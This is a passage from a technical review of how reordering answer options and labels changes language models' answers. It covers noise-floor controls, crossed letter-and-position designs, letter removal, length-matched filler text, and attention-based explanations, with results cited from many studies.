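When Paruchuri and colleagues raised the temperature, the ordering excess shrank. For answer options, it fell from 5.2 points at temperature zero to an average of 1.7 at higher temperatures for Gemini-Pro, and from 4.9 to 2.2 for Gemini-Flash. An item counts as flipped only once, however many times its answer changes, so reordering can't add to the count if random variation has already flipped the item. The smaller excess therefore doesn't show that order had almost stopped mattering.

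A made-up item shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that the model prefers option A in the canonical order and in two of the other five orderings, and option B in the remaining three. The table gives the chance of a flip for different probabilities of choosing the preferred option:

| Probability of the preferred option | Six identical calls | Six orderings | Ordering excess |
|---|---|---|---|
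| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 80% | 73.8% | 99.2% | 25.4 points |
| 60% | 94.9% | 97.2% | 2.3 points |

Changing the order reverses the model's preference in every row. In the last row, the probability of A falls from 60% to 40%, but the ordering excess is close to zero.

The team had more success with a measure of how far accuracy moves between orderings, corrected for random variation. At higher temperatures, this measure fell only from 13.4 to 10.2 points for Gemini-Pro and from 17.3 to 14.1 for Gemini-Flash. They have no matching comparison for the open-weight models, whose runs they repeated only at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

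### Ten models on a rating task

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, applied a smaller version of the control to more models. They asked ten models to rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. In the natural order, 1 meant very negative and 5 very positive. In the reversed order, 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, and the team changed the 25 worked examples in the prompt to match. They then translated each number back to its meaning, so a model that returned 5 both times had flipped from one end of the scale to the other.

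At a temperature of 0.7, they compared two runs of the same prompt, then compared a run in natural order with one in reversed order. Both comparisons use two calls per sentence, so the counts match. They collected the answers in June 2026:

| Model | Changed on repetition | Changed on reversal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 16.5% | < 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% | < 0.001 |
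| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.0% | 18.5% | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% | 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0% | 18.5% | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% | 0.338 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% | 0.067 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5% | 15.5% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% | 0.240 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which here compares the number of sentences that flipped only on reversal with the number that flipped only on repetition. If order had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. For the first six models in the table, flips on reversal outnumbered flips on repetition by more than chance would easily produce, although the evidence for GPT-5.4 is fairly weak given that the team ran ten such tests.

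The other four results don't rule out an order effect. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each flipped on ten more sentences after the reversal than after the repetition (20 versus 10 for GPT-5.4, and 42 versus 32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro). The difference was significant only for GPT-5.4, because DeepSeek V4 Pro had more random flips to obscure it. All four models flipped more often on reversal than on repetition, and 200 sentences are too few to tell a modest order effect from none.

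Wang and colleagues go further and argue that all four have an order effect, which the noise hides. Their evidence is an earlier run at temperature zero, in which reversing the scale changed 8.5% to 19.5% of each model's answers. They attribute all these changes to the order because they treat decoding at temperature zero as deterministic. That assumption is doubtful here because they used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host the models, and let it choose the host. Two requests could therefore have ended up in different batches, and possibly on different companies' machines.

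They also point out that the 95% confidence interval for every flip rate at temperature zero excludes zero. But the lower end of the type of interval they used is above zero whenever even one answer changes. They needed to compare the flip rates with those from repeating identical prompts at temperature zero, which the study doesn't do. Order may well affect all ten models, but the evidence for these four is inconclusive.

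Hidden reasoning may explain why the four models were so noisy. Every model returned a single visible character, but these four also generated more hidden tokens than any of the others, with averages ranging from 156 to 512 per answer. Three of them had the highest noise floors in the study. But Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 126 hidden tokens and had a noise floor of only 4.5%, so the number of hidden tokens can't fully explain the noise.

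### Several calls under each ordering

Repeating only the canonical order is also a weak control because the noise may differ between orderings. Suppose a model chooses option A with probability 0.6 in canonical order and 0.9 in another order. Two canonical calls disagree 48% of the time, while a canonical call and a reordered call disagree only 42% of the time. The ordering excess is −6 points, even though the order has a large effect. Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction can give a negative result when noise dominates.

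Making several calls under each ordering solves this problem. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of choosing A under two orderings of a question with two options. Calls under different orderings disagree with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Calls under the same ordering disagree, on average over the two orderings, with probability $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

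$$(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

This is zero only if the order makes no difference to the probabilities, and it can't be negative. In the example, it is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9 points. An estimate from a few calls can still fall below zero by chance, but more calls bring it closer to the true value.

Paruchuri and colleagues tried a small version of this design with the six commercial models in their audit. They made three calls under each ordering and took the majority answer. For every model, the resulting flip rate was within four points of the rate from single calls. If noise had caused most of the flips, the majority vote should have removed many of them. This evidence is helpful but limited, because three calls don't settle a close decision. If a model chooses one of two options 70% of the time, the majority of three calls will still favor the other option 22% of the time.

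In the same check, the three identical calls disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for ChatGPT 5.5. A noise floor measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, even one from the same company.

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) collected 100 answers from each of five open-weight models for every text and every version of the prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. They compared the distributions of answers, rather than counting flips, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. When the models rated politeness, reversing the list of labels produced average divergences from 0.17 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.60 for Mixtral-8x7B. Changing a conjunction in the prompt, one of the smallest edits, produced only 0.03 to 0.06. Random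 variation can hardly explain the effect of the reversal, since it would have affected both comparisons about equally.

The divergence also depends on the number of answers. The team gave some of the same prompts to human annotators, ten for each text and prompt. The average divergence was 0.32 for the humans and 0.22 for the models, but the human figure barely changed from one edit to another. The team attributes the higher human figure to the smaller samples, since two sets of ten answers can differ considerably even when nothing has changed.

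The main drawback of the stronger design is that it requires more model calls. For 150 items, six orderings and six identical calls per item require 1,800 calls per model, while five calls under each of six orderings require 4,500. Li and colleagues used about 13,500 GPU hours for their whole study.

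## Matched prompts that separate position, letter, content and length

Repeated calls can show that reordering the options changes more answers than random variation does, but not which part of the reordering is responsible, because an ordinary shuffle changes several features of the prompt at once. When the options in the radiator question rotate by one, "heat" moves from the first line to the second, its letter changes from A to B, and "electrical" is now above it. Any of these three changes could flip the answer.

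With a matched control, which changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, any flips beyond the noise floor must come from that feature. Such a control is hard to build for a multiple-choice question, because one option can't move without displacing another, and the letters normally follow the lines. The table shows four edits of the radiator question:

| Prompt | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
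|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | A. heat | B. light | C. solar | D. electrical |
| Rotated by 1 | A. electrical | B. heat | C. light | D. solar |
| Letters reassigned | C. heat | A. light | D. solar | B. electrical |
| Letters removed | heat | light | solar | electrical |
| Wrong options permuted | A. heat | B. solar | C. electrical | D. light |

Reassigning the letters comes closest to the ideal because every option keeps its line and its neighbors. However, the resulting prompt looks odd, and that alone may make a model do worse.

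### Moving the correct option

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) formally sets out a design in which researchers move the correct option through the positions, which also displaces other options. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* kept this disturbance small by swapping the correct option with whichever option held the target position, leaving the other two in place. But the first option was still always labelled A, so, as the paper acknowledges, the design can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

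Cyclic rotation has the same limit. Its advantage is that every option appears once on every line, so a preference for certain content can't pass for a preference for a position. It also allows a test of whether the neighboring options matter. Suppose that an option's score depended only on its own text and its line, which also determines its letter. In rotation $s$, option $o$ would then have the log-probability

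$$\log p_s(o) = f(o, r_s) - c_s$$

where $r_s$ is the option's line in that rotation and $c_s$ is the same for all options. Over $K$ rotations, the option occupies each line once, so its average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} f(o, r) - \bar{c}$$

The sum does not depend on the order from which the rotations started, so the option with the highest average should be the same after any shuffle.

*Consider, Then Choose* averaged each option's score over all rotations of the option list, before and after shuffling the list. The shuffle changed the top option on 11.6% of items for Qwen3-8B and 7.1% for Gemma 4 12B, averaged over five datasets. Rounding explains little of this. With only two options, the rotations cover every possible order, so a shuffle can change the averages only through rounding, and fewer than 1% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed. An option's score must therefore also depend on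 how the other options are arranged around it.

### Crossing letters with positions

To separate letters from positions, a researcher has to break the link between them, so that A sometimes labels the second line. Suppose a test with two options uses every combination of letter and position equally often, and each option's text appears equally often in each combination. These invented figures show how often the model chooses an option in each case:

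| | Labeled A | Labeled B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listed first** | 80% | 56% | 68% |
| **Listed second** | 44% | 20% | 32% |
| **Average** | 62% | 38% | |

The position effect is 68 − 32 = 36 points, and the letter effect is 62 − 38 = 24 points. (The diagonals each add up to 100% because one option is first and labeled A exactly when the other is second and labeled B.)

An ordinary swap always puts A on the first line, so it yields only the 80% and the 20%. The 60-point difference is the sum of the position and letter effects, and the data can't show how much comes from each. The effects can also cancel. If a model favored the first position by 30 points and the letter B by 30 points, an ordinary swap would show an even split, as if the model had no preference.

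Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran a crossed design of this kind at Columbia Business School. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. The model was the version of June 2023, at temperature zero. Each of the 180 triplets appeared in 32 prompts, which covered every combination of five features:

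- letters or symbols as labels
- the order of the two labels
- the order of the two sets
- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
- whether it asked for an explanation

The team drew the sets at random, so an unbiased model would choose each position and each label half the time. GPT-4 gave 5,447 usable answers to the 5,760 prompts. It chose the first-listed option 63% of the time, and when the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74% of the time.

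The 63% is an average over two very different situations. The published percentages imply these effects, calculated in the same way as in the invented example:

| Labels | First-listed option chosen | Position effect | Favored label chosen | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (B, C) | 53.55% | 7 points | B, 74.27% | 49 points |
| Symbols (%, *) | 73.35% | 47 points | %, 54.16% | 8 points |

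When the options were labeled with letters, GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the label, but with symbols they depended mostly on position. Brucks and Toubia suggest the model relies more on order when the labels are a weaker cue. A researcher who switched to symbols to remove the letter preference would have ended up with a position preference of about the same size.

The balance also depends on the task and the model. A follow-up used single words instead of sets, with only letters as labels and 64,800 prompts. The effects were similar in size, at 29 points for the first position and 33 for the letter B. Symbols didn't help with Llama 3.1, which chose B in 76.70% of cases and the percent sign in 76.73%. All these models are old now, so the design will stay useful longer than the rates.

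This design still confounds letter and position with nearness to the reference set. The reference set was always labeled A and came first, so B was nearer to it in the alphabet and the first-listed option was nearer to it on the page. GPT-4 chose B in 80% of cases when asked for the closer set but in 69% when asked for the farther one, so part of the apparent preference for B may be an association between B and A. Testing this would require a different label on the reference set. The university's press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), announced a "bias for 'Option A'", although A was never one of the available answers.

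### Taking the letters away

Zheng and colleagues also tried to find out whether letters or positions were behind the shifts in their answer-moving experiment. They measured the imbalance with RStd, the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that hold the correct option. It is zero when a model does equally well wherever the correct option is. They then either shuffled the letters, so that B could label any line, or removed them. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo:

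| Prompt | RStd, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letters | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the letters prevented a preference for a position from producing an imbalance between letters, but the imbalance stayed about the same. Removing the letters almost eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models' main problem was a preference for particular letters.

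That fits GPT-3.5-turbo well, but not all 20 models. Removing the letters left a pronounced imbalance in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, and slightly increased the imbalance in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B on MMLU and ARC. The team attributes the increase to letter and position preferences that had partly canceled each other out.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (*When Benchmarks are Targets*, 2024) repeated the shuffling test, moving each letter with its option. The change in RStd varied so much between models that they considered the test inconclusive about position. They also replaced the letters with other symbols, including rare ones with no natural order. Accuracy fell in every model, and the imbalance grew in most.

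Removing the letters also means the model can no longer answer with one. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write out the option it chose, and for the open-weight models they compared the probabilities of the full option texts, adjusted for length. The "no letters" prompt therefore differs from the standard one in both how the options are labelled and how the answer is obtained, and either difference could explain the drop in RStd.

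Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made the two changes one at a time. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open-weight model that accepts images, 191 questions about details in pictures, in every possible order of the options. In the middle row of this table, the letters are still in the prompt, but the script scores the option texts instead of the letters:

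| Options in the prompt | What the script scores | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With letters | Letters | 83% | 40% |
| With letters | Option texts | 54% | 45% |
| Without letters | Option texts | 39% | 47% |

Changing the form of the answer reduced the flip rate by 29 points, and removing the letters reduced it by another 15. In this model, the form of the answer mattered more than the letters in the prompt, which is a reason to be careful with Zheng and colleagues' conclusion. But the two reductions might differ in size if the changes were made in the other order. A complete two-by-two design also needs a prompt without letters that still asks for a letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, included such a prompt, with identical dashes in front of the options. Their main result, a threefold drop in the variance of accuracy across orderings, compares prompts that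 differ in both features, so it can't be attributed to the dashes alone.

In the last row, with no letters in the prompt or the answer, LLaVA still flipped on 39% of the questions, so a preference for letters can't be the whole explanation. Sampling didn't cause the flips, because the script read the probabilities directly. Rounding probably didn't either, since on a subset of 75 questions without letters, the model flipped on 51% at the usual numerical precision and 52% at a higher one. Two other small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, also flipped both with and without letters.

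The size of the effect is less informative because low accuracy leaves room for many flips. LLaVA scored 47% on these questions, not far above the 36% expected from random guessing on 107 four-option and 84 two-option questions.

Removing letters can strengthen a position preference, as the symbols did for GPT-4. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, so this supports the GPT-4 result only indirectly.

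### Moving only the wrong options

When only the wrong options change places and the correct option keeps its line and letter, a flip can't be caused by moving the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a question about which cartoon character appears on a clock. The correct option, Mickey Mouse, was second in both orders, but LLaVA chose it in one order and Bugs Bunny in the other, whether or not the options had letters.

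This still leaves two explanations. Bugs Bunny may have moved to a position that the model favors, or the new order may have changed how the model scored options that hadn't moved. To separate these explanations, the researcher has to keep the two competing options in place and move only the others. With four options, the only way to do this is to swap the remaining two.

Longer lists give more room for this. *Consider, Then Choose* used questions with 20 options and first had the model score each option alone, which identifies the leading candidates without any influence from order. It then shuffled either the leading candidates or all the others, and compared the results with a full shuffle:

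| Options shuffled | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Leading candidates only | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| All other options only | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All options | 17.8% | 11.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, rearranging only the options the model had ranked low changed almost as many answers as a full shuffle, even though the leading candidates kept their lines and letters. This agrees with the rotation averages, which also imply that the surrounding options matter. The test is imperfect because some of these flips may be to or from an option that moved. The first two rows also add up to more than the third, so the full flip rate can't be divided between the leading candidates and the other options.

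### Adding meaningless text of a fixed length

Adding a line that states the user's opinion also makes the prompt longer, so a changed answer may be due to the opinion or just to the extra text. A length-matched control adds the same amount of irrelevant text instead.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the effect of such text by itself. They built a vocabulary of 10,000 random letter strings, each three to eight letters long, and removed any common English words. They used it to make ten passages of 10,000 tokens each, which they placed before the question as a separate message. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They turned reasoning off, or used its lowest setting if the model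 didn't allow that.

The team sampled 20 answers to each question without a passage and 20 with one (two for each of the ten passages), all at temperature 1. For each question $i$, they calculated $\Delta_i$, the share of correct answers with a passage minus the share without. The average of $\Delta_i$ is the ordinary change in accuracy. The average of $|\Delta_i|$, which they call instability, counts gains and losses alike. They also report the average drop on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most.

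The last two measures have a noise floor of their own. To estimate it, the team repeatedly drew both sets of 20 from the answers without a passage, calculated the same measures, and subtracted the average results. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced the instability from 6.7 to 4.6 points. These are the corrected results on that benchmark, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop on the worst-hit 10% |
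|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Average accuracy barely changed for most models, because random letter strings made some questions harder and others easier. GPT-4.1's average didn't change at all, but it lost about 20 points on the questions where its accuracy fell most. Instability doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, so it isn't a flip rate.

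Selecting the worst-hit questions exaggerates the damage, since some of them will have done badly by chance in that set of answers. The team therefore also used half of the answers to choose the worst 10% of questions and measured the drop on the other half. GPT-5.4 still lost 29 points on the chosen MMLU-Pro questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 to 38. This is stronger evidence than the corrected averages that meaningless text seriously lowers accuracy on some questions.

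The affected questions were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' $\Delta_i$ averaged 0.00. Their most affected tenths, of 50 questions each, had a Jaccard index (shared questions divided by questions in either group) of 0.09, which means they shared about eight questions, compared with five by chance. Noise can't explain the low correlation, because when the team split one model's answers into halves and compared the two sets of $\Delta_i$, the correlation averaged 0.73. Each model has its own fairly stable set of fragile questions, so a list compiled with one model is almost useless for predicting which questions another will get wrong.

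Within a single model, the kind of text matters less. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random real tokens, random web pages, and a history of 20 earlier questions and answers. Between kinds of text, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The question history caused the most instability, which they attribute to its resemblance to the task. But the comparison doesn't hold length constant, because the history had a fixed number of turns and the other texts had a fixed number of tokens.

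Ten tokens of random strings were enough to cause some instability, and longer passages generally caused more. For GPT-5.4, short and long passages also affected largely different questions. The changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A control for a one-line addition should be one line long, because a much longer passage would disturb different questions.

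## Why order changes an answer

### A content score plus a preference for a position

In the simplest explanation, a model's score for an option has two parts. One depends on what the option says, and the other only on its letter or its place in the list. On the scale of the logits, option $o$ at position $r$ scores

$$\text{score}(o, r) = c(o) + b(r)$$

where $c$ is the content score and $b$ is the preference for that position and its letter. Reordering gives each option a different $b$ and leaves $c$ alone.

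Suppose that a question has two options and that being at A is worth 0.5 points. The table shows an invented near tie and an invented clear case, with the probability of the winning option in brackets:

| Content scores | Right option at A | Wrong option at A |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie: right 2.0, wrong 1.8 | 2.5 to 1.8, right option wins (67%) | 2.0 to 2.3, wrong option wins (57%) |
| Clear case: right 4.0, wrong 1.8 | 4.5 to 1.8, right option wins (94%) | 4.0 to 2.3, right option wins (85%) |

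In the near tie, the right option leads by only 0.2 points on content, so whichever option is at A wins. In the clear case, the preference moves the probability by nine points but can't change the answer. A two-option question flips exactly when

$$|c(o_1) - c(o_2)| < |b(A) - b(B)|$$

In the extreme case, the content gives the model no information about which option is correct, and its answer depends only on its preference for certain positions or letters. Its accuracy with the correct option at a given position then equals the share of its answers that fall on that position, so the accuracies for the four positions add up to 1. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this with the options of legal questions, shown without the questions. For Amazon's Nova Pro, the four accuracies added up to 1.085, an average of 27%, which 400 items can't distinguish from guessing. The model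 still preferred some positions to others. On these items, its preference depended more on position than on the letter, unlike in the letter-removal experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The radiator question shows that a strong enough position preference can change the answer even when the content scores aren't close. With "electrical" at A, it had a probability of 0.56 and "heat" had 0.44. One rotation later, "electrical" was at B and had at most 0.01, while "heat" still had 0.44. The ratio of "electrical" to "heat" fell by a factor of more than 50, or about 4 points on the logit scale. If Phi-3-mini likes B, C and D about equally, being at A must be worth at least 4 points, and "heat", the right answer, must lead "electrical" by nearly as much on content. With "heat" at A, the two effects would add up to a lead of about 8 points, and the model would look almost certain.

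### How well a narrow gap predicts a flip

If the explanation is right, items should flip mostly when the model gives its top two options similar probabilities. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest letter probabilities in canonical order, then checked whether items with narrower gaps were more likely to flip. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipping item has a narrower gap than a randomly chosen stable item from the same model and benchmark. An AUC of 0.5 means the gap predicts flipping no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

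The median AUC across all combinations of model and benchmark was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.86). The AUC only compares items in pairs, so this doesn't mean that the gap classifies 85% of items correctly.

Two features of the test could inflate the figure. The gap comes from the canonical order, which is also one of the orders used to count flips. And hard items tend to have both narrow gaps and wrong answers, while an item that is right in every order can't flip. Ok and colleagues therefore repeated the test with several restrictions, using benchmarks with at least three options:

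| Comparison | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| All items | 0.87 |
| Canonical answer left out when counting flips | 0.82 |
| Same, only items with a wrong canonical answer | 0.63 |
| Only items wrong under every ordering | 0.76 |
| Canonical answer left out, only items of similar difficulty compared | 0.75 |

The fourth row is the most useful because all its items have an accuracy of zero, so accuracy can't explain why some move between wrong options while others stay on the same one. The gap still separates the two groups, though less well than for items in general. The third row's 0.63 is much weaker, so a narrow gap predicts flips poorly when the model starts from a wrong answer.

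These are associations, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips. An unfamiliar topic, for example, might both narrow the gap and make the model rely more on the prompt's layout. The measured gap also includes the model's preference for whichever letters the two options have in canonical order, so it differs from the content gap in the formula. The radiator question flips even though it would probably have a wide gap in canonical order.

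A more direct test is to remove the preference. If every score were a content score plus a fixed preference for each letter, subtracting the preference would stop all the flips. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's average preference on 5% of the items and removed it from the rest, but the flip rate fell by only about 2%. The estimate did predict which letters the flipping answers landed on. On four-option benchmarks, the median cosine between the estimated preferences and where the flipping answers landed was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. When the team assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters, the cosine was −0.10.

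A fixed preference therefore explains the direction of flips much better than their number. The estimate may have been inaccurate, or the preference may vary from item to item. The formula also leaves out the arrangement of neighboring options, which changed the choices of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B even after averaging over all positions.

### Causal attention

The design of the models offers one reason why neighbors matter. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it layer by layer. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from some tokens' vectors into others. In the usual type, the decoder-only transformer, a token can take information only from itself and the tokens before it. This restriction is called causal attention. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw attention score between token $i$ and token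 $j$, token $i$ gives token $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

In the canonical radiator question, the model computes the vectors for "heat" without any information about the other options, because they come later. After one rotation, the vectors for "heat" can contain information about "electrical". The word therefore has different vectors in the two orderings of the same question, even before the model compares the options.

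Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, studied a larger reordering. They gave 21 decoder-only models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters reading questions from four benchmarks, and placed the passage either before or after the question and options. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, although the prompts contained the same information. Ok and Lee tested three explanations for this gap of almost 15 points.

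Models may answer more accurately when the passage comes first because such prompts are more common in their training data. If so, instruction-tuned models should have a larger gap between the two orders than their base versions, since such prompts are common in instruction data. In nine matched pairs, the gaps were about the same, at 14.1 points for the instruction-tuned models and 14.7 for the base models. Five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points. Ok and Lee consider the explanation ruled out, but these results are not enough to do so, because base models also learn from text that may usually put passages before questions, and five examples are very little practice by comparison.

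There is good evidence that the models don't forget the options when a long passage follows them. When asked to repeat each option, they did so correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

Causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, may explain why models do worse when the passage comes after the options. In that order, the options' vectors can't contain anything from the passage. The final token can still draw on both, but all the matching of options to evidence has to happen there. If this explanation is right, models without the restriction should have little or no gap between the two orders. Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt with attention in both directions, had an average gap of 2.3 points. BERT and similar models had almost none, but they scored only 21% to 24% on four-option questions, where guessing would give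 25%. The Flan-T5 comparison is therefore more informative, although its training also differed from that of the other models.

Ok and Lee then changed the flow of information inside the decoder-only models:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, options blocked from using it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
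| Passage last, options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another, recovered about 40% of the gap, and repeating the options recovered 56%. These results are strong evidence that the options' access to the passage matters, but they leave much of the gap unexplained. The blocking experiment is harder to interpret because it lowered accuracy to 12 points below the ordinary passage-last prompt, in which the options can't use the passage either. Some of the drop must therefore have another cause, perhaps that training never included such a blockage.

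This experiment moved the passage and kept the options in order, so it doesn't directly explain why reordering options flips answers. However, putting the passage last lowered scores by 22.4 points when the correct option was at A and by only 9.9 when it was at D, so the effect of an option's position can depend on the rest of the prompt. Causal attention alone doesn't predict which letter a model will prefer, because all these models use it and their preferences differ.

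### From the chosen content to a letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to identify the right content and then find its letter. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when they compared the probabilities of the option texts, but 26%, about chance, when they compared those of the letters. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% with the texts and 68% with the letters.

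They then looked inside the largest version for the components that raise the score of the correct letter. They found 45 (32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately) that accounted for 80% of the total direct increase. Their account has three steps:

1. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the correct option to the final token.
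2. "Correct letter" heads use this information to pick out the matching letter earlier in the prompt.
3. The same heads raise that letter's score in the output.

Other components behaved more like a built-in preference for particular letters. Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option was correct, and most of the feed-forward layers strongly supported only one or two letters. Such components could produce the $b(r)$ in the formula, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't test whether they cause flips. Their account of the correct letter heads is also incomplete. They had described these heads as finding the "Nth item" in a list, but a simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance when they replaced A to D with random capitals.

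*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looked for the layer at which a model selects its answer letter. The researchers ran a model on two versions of a question, one with the correct option at A and one with it at B, then copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the vector at layer 24 changed the answer from A to B. Later layers mainly raised the score of the letter already selected.

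When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D at first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in a late layer. This suggests that the models are somewhat biased toward the usual letters, even when those letters don't appear in the prompt.

More recent work also separates the choice of content from the choice of letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) patched the vectors at the line break after each option. When the options had changed places, moving a vector to the same content in the other prompt worked much better than moving it to the same letter. Of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B tolerated vectors matched by letter better, while inserting a vector next to the wrong content did harm in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*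 (2025) studied attention heads that copy the label in questions about images. Label sets with higher accuracy also had a larger difference in attention between the top two labels. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some labels make the last step easier.

A flip could therefore begin with a near tie between the contents of two options, or with an error in matching the selected content to its letter. The second possibility fits the result for LLaVA, which flipped on fewer questions when the script scored option texts instead of letters. But Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so errors may involve components other than the ones they found.

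All this work used open-weight or older models. Order may have little effect on some of the newest commercial models. Ok and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol for one-letter answers to MMLU questions, and two calls disagreed on 1.6% of items when the order differed and on 1.7% when it was the same. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 21.0% and 16.8%, a small but statistically clear order effect.

### Restoring a standard order

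A model would be immune to reordering if it sorted the options into a standard order, such as alphabetical, before choosing. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, proved that a simplified decoder-only transformer can't do even an easier version of this sorting step. In the easier version, the model receives the reordered list and an exact description of how it was reordered, and has to write the original list into its own vectors.

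For any setting of the model's parameters and any actual reordering, there is some list that the model fails to restore to its original order. In a two-item example, positions 1 and 2 hold the description, and positions 3 and 4 hold "light" and "heat", which were originally in the order "heat", "light". Information can't move to an earlier position, so the model can't write "heat" before position 4. "Light" would then have to go in position 5, which doesn't exist. Every reordering causes this problem because at least one item has to move toward the front, and adding layers doesn't help.

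Alur and colleagues also proved that two layers are enough if attention runs in both directions. In a small experiment with lists of ten items, a model with causal attention did no better than random guessing, while one without it was almost perfect. Two layers are also enough with causal attention if blank tokens follow the list. In the example, the blank tokens at positions 5 and 6 would provide the missing space.

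The proof covers only a transformer with attention layers, simplified position codes and one particular input format. Leaving out the feed-forward layers probably matters little, since they can't carry information between tokens. More importantly, sorting is only one way to make an answer independent of order. A model could also score each option separately, then select the highest score at the final token, which has access to all the options. The theorem therefore doesn't show that decoder-only models must change their answers when options are reordered.

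### What written reasoning changes

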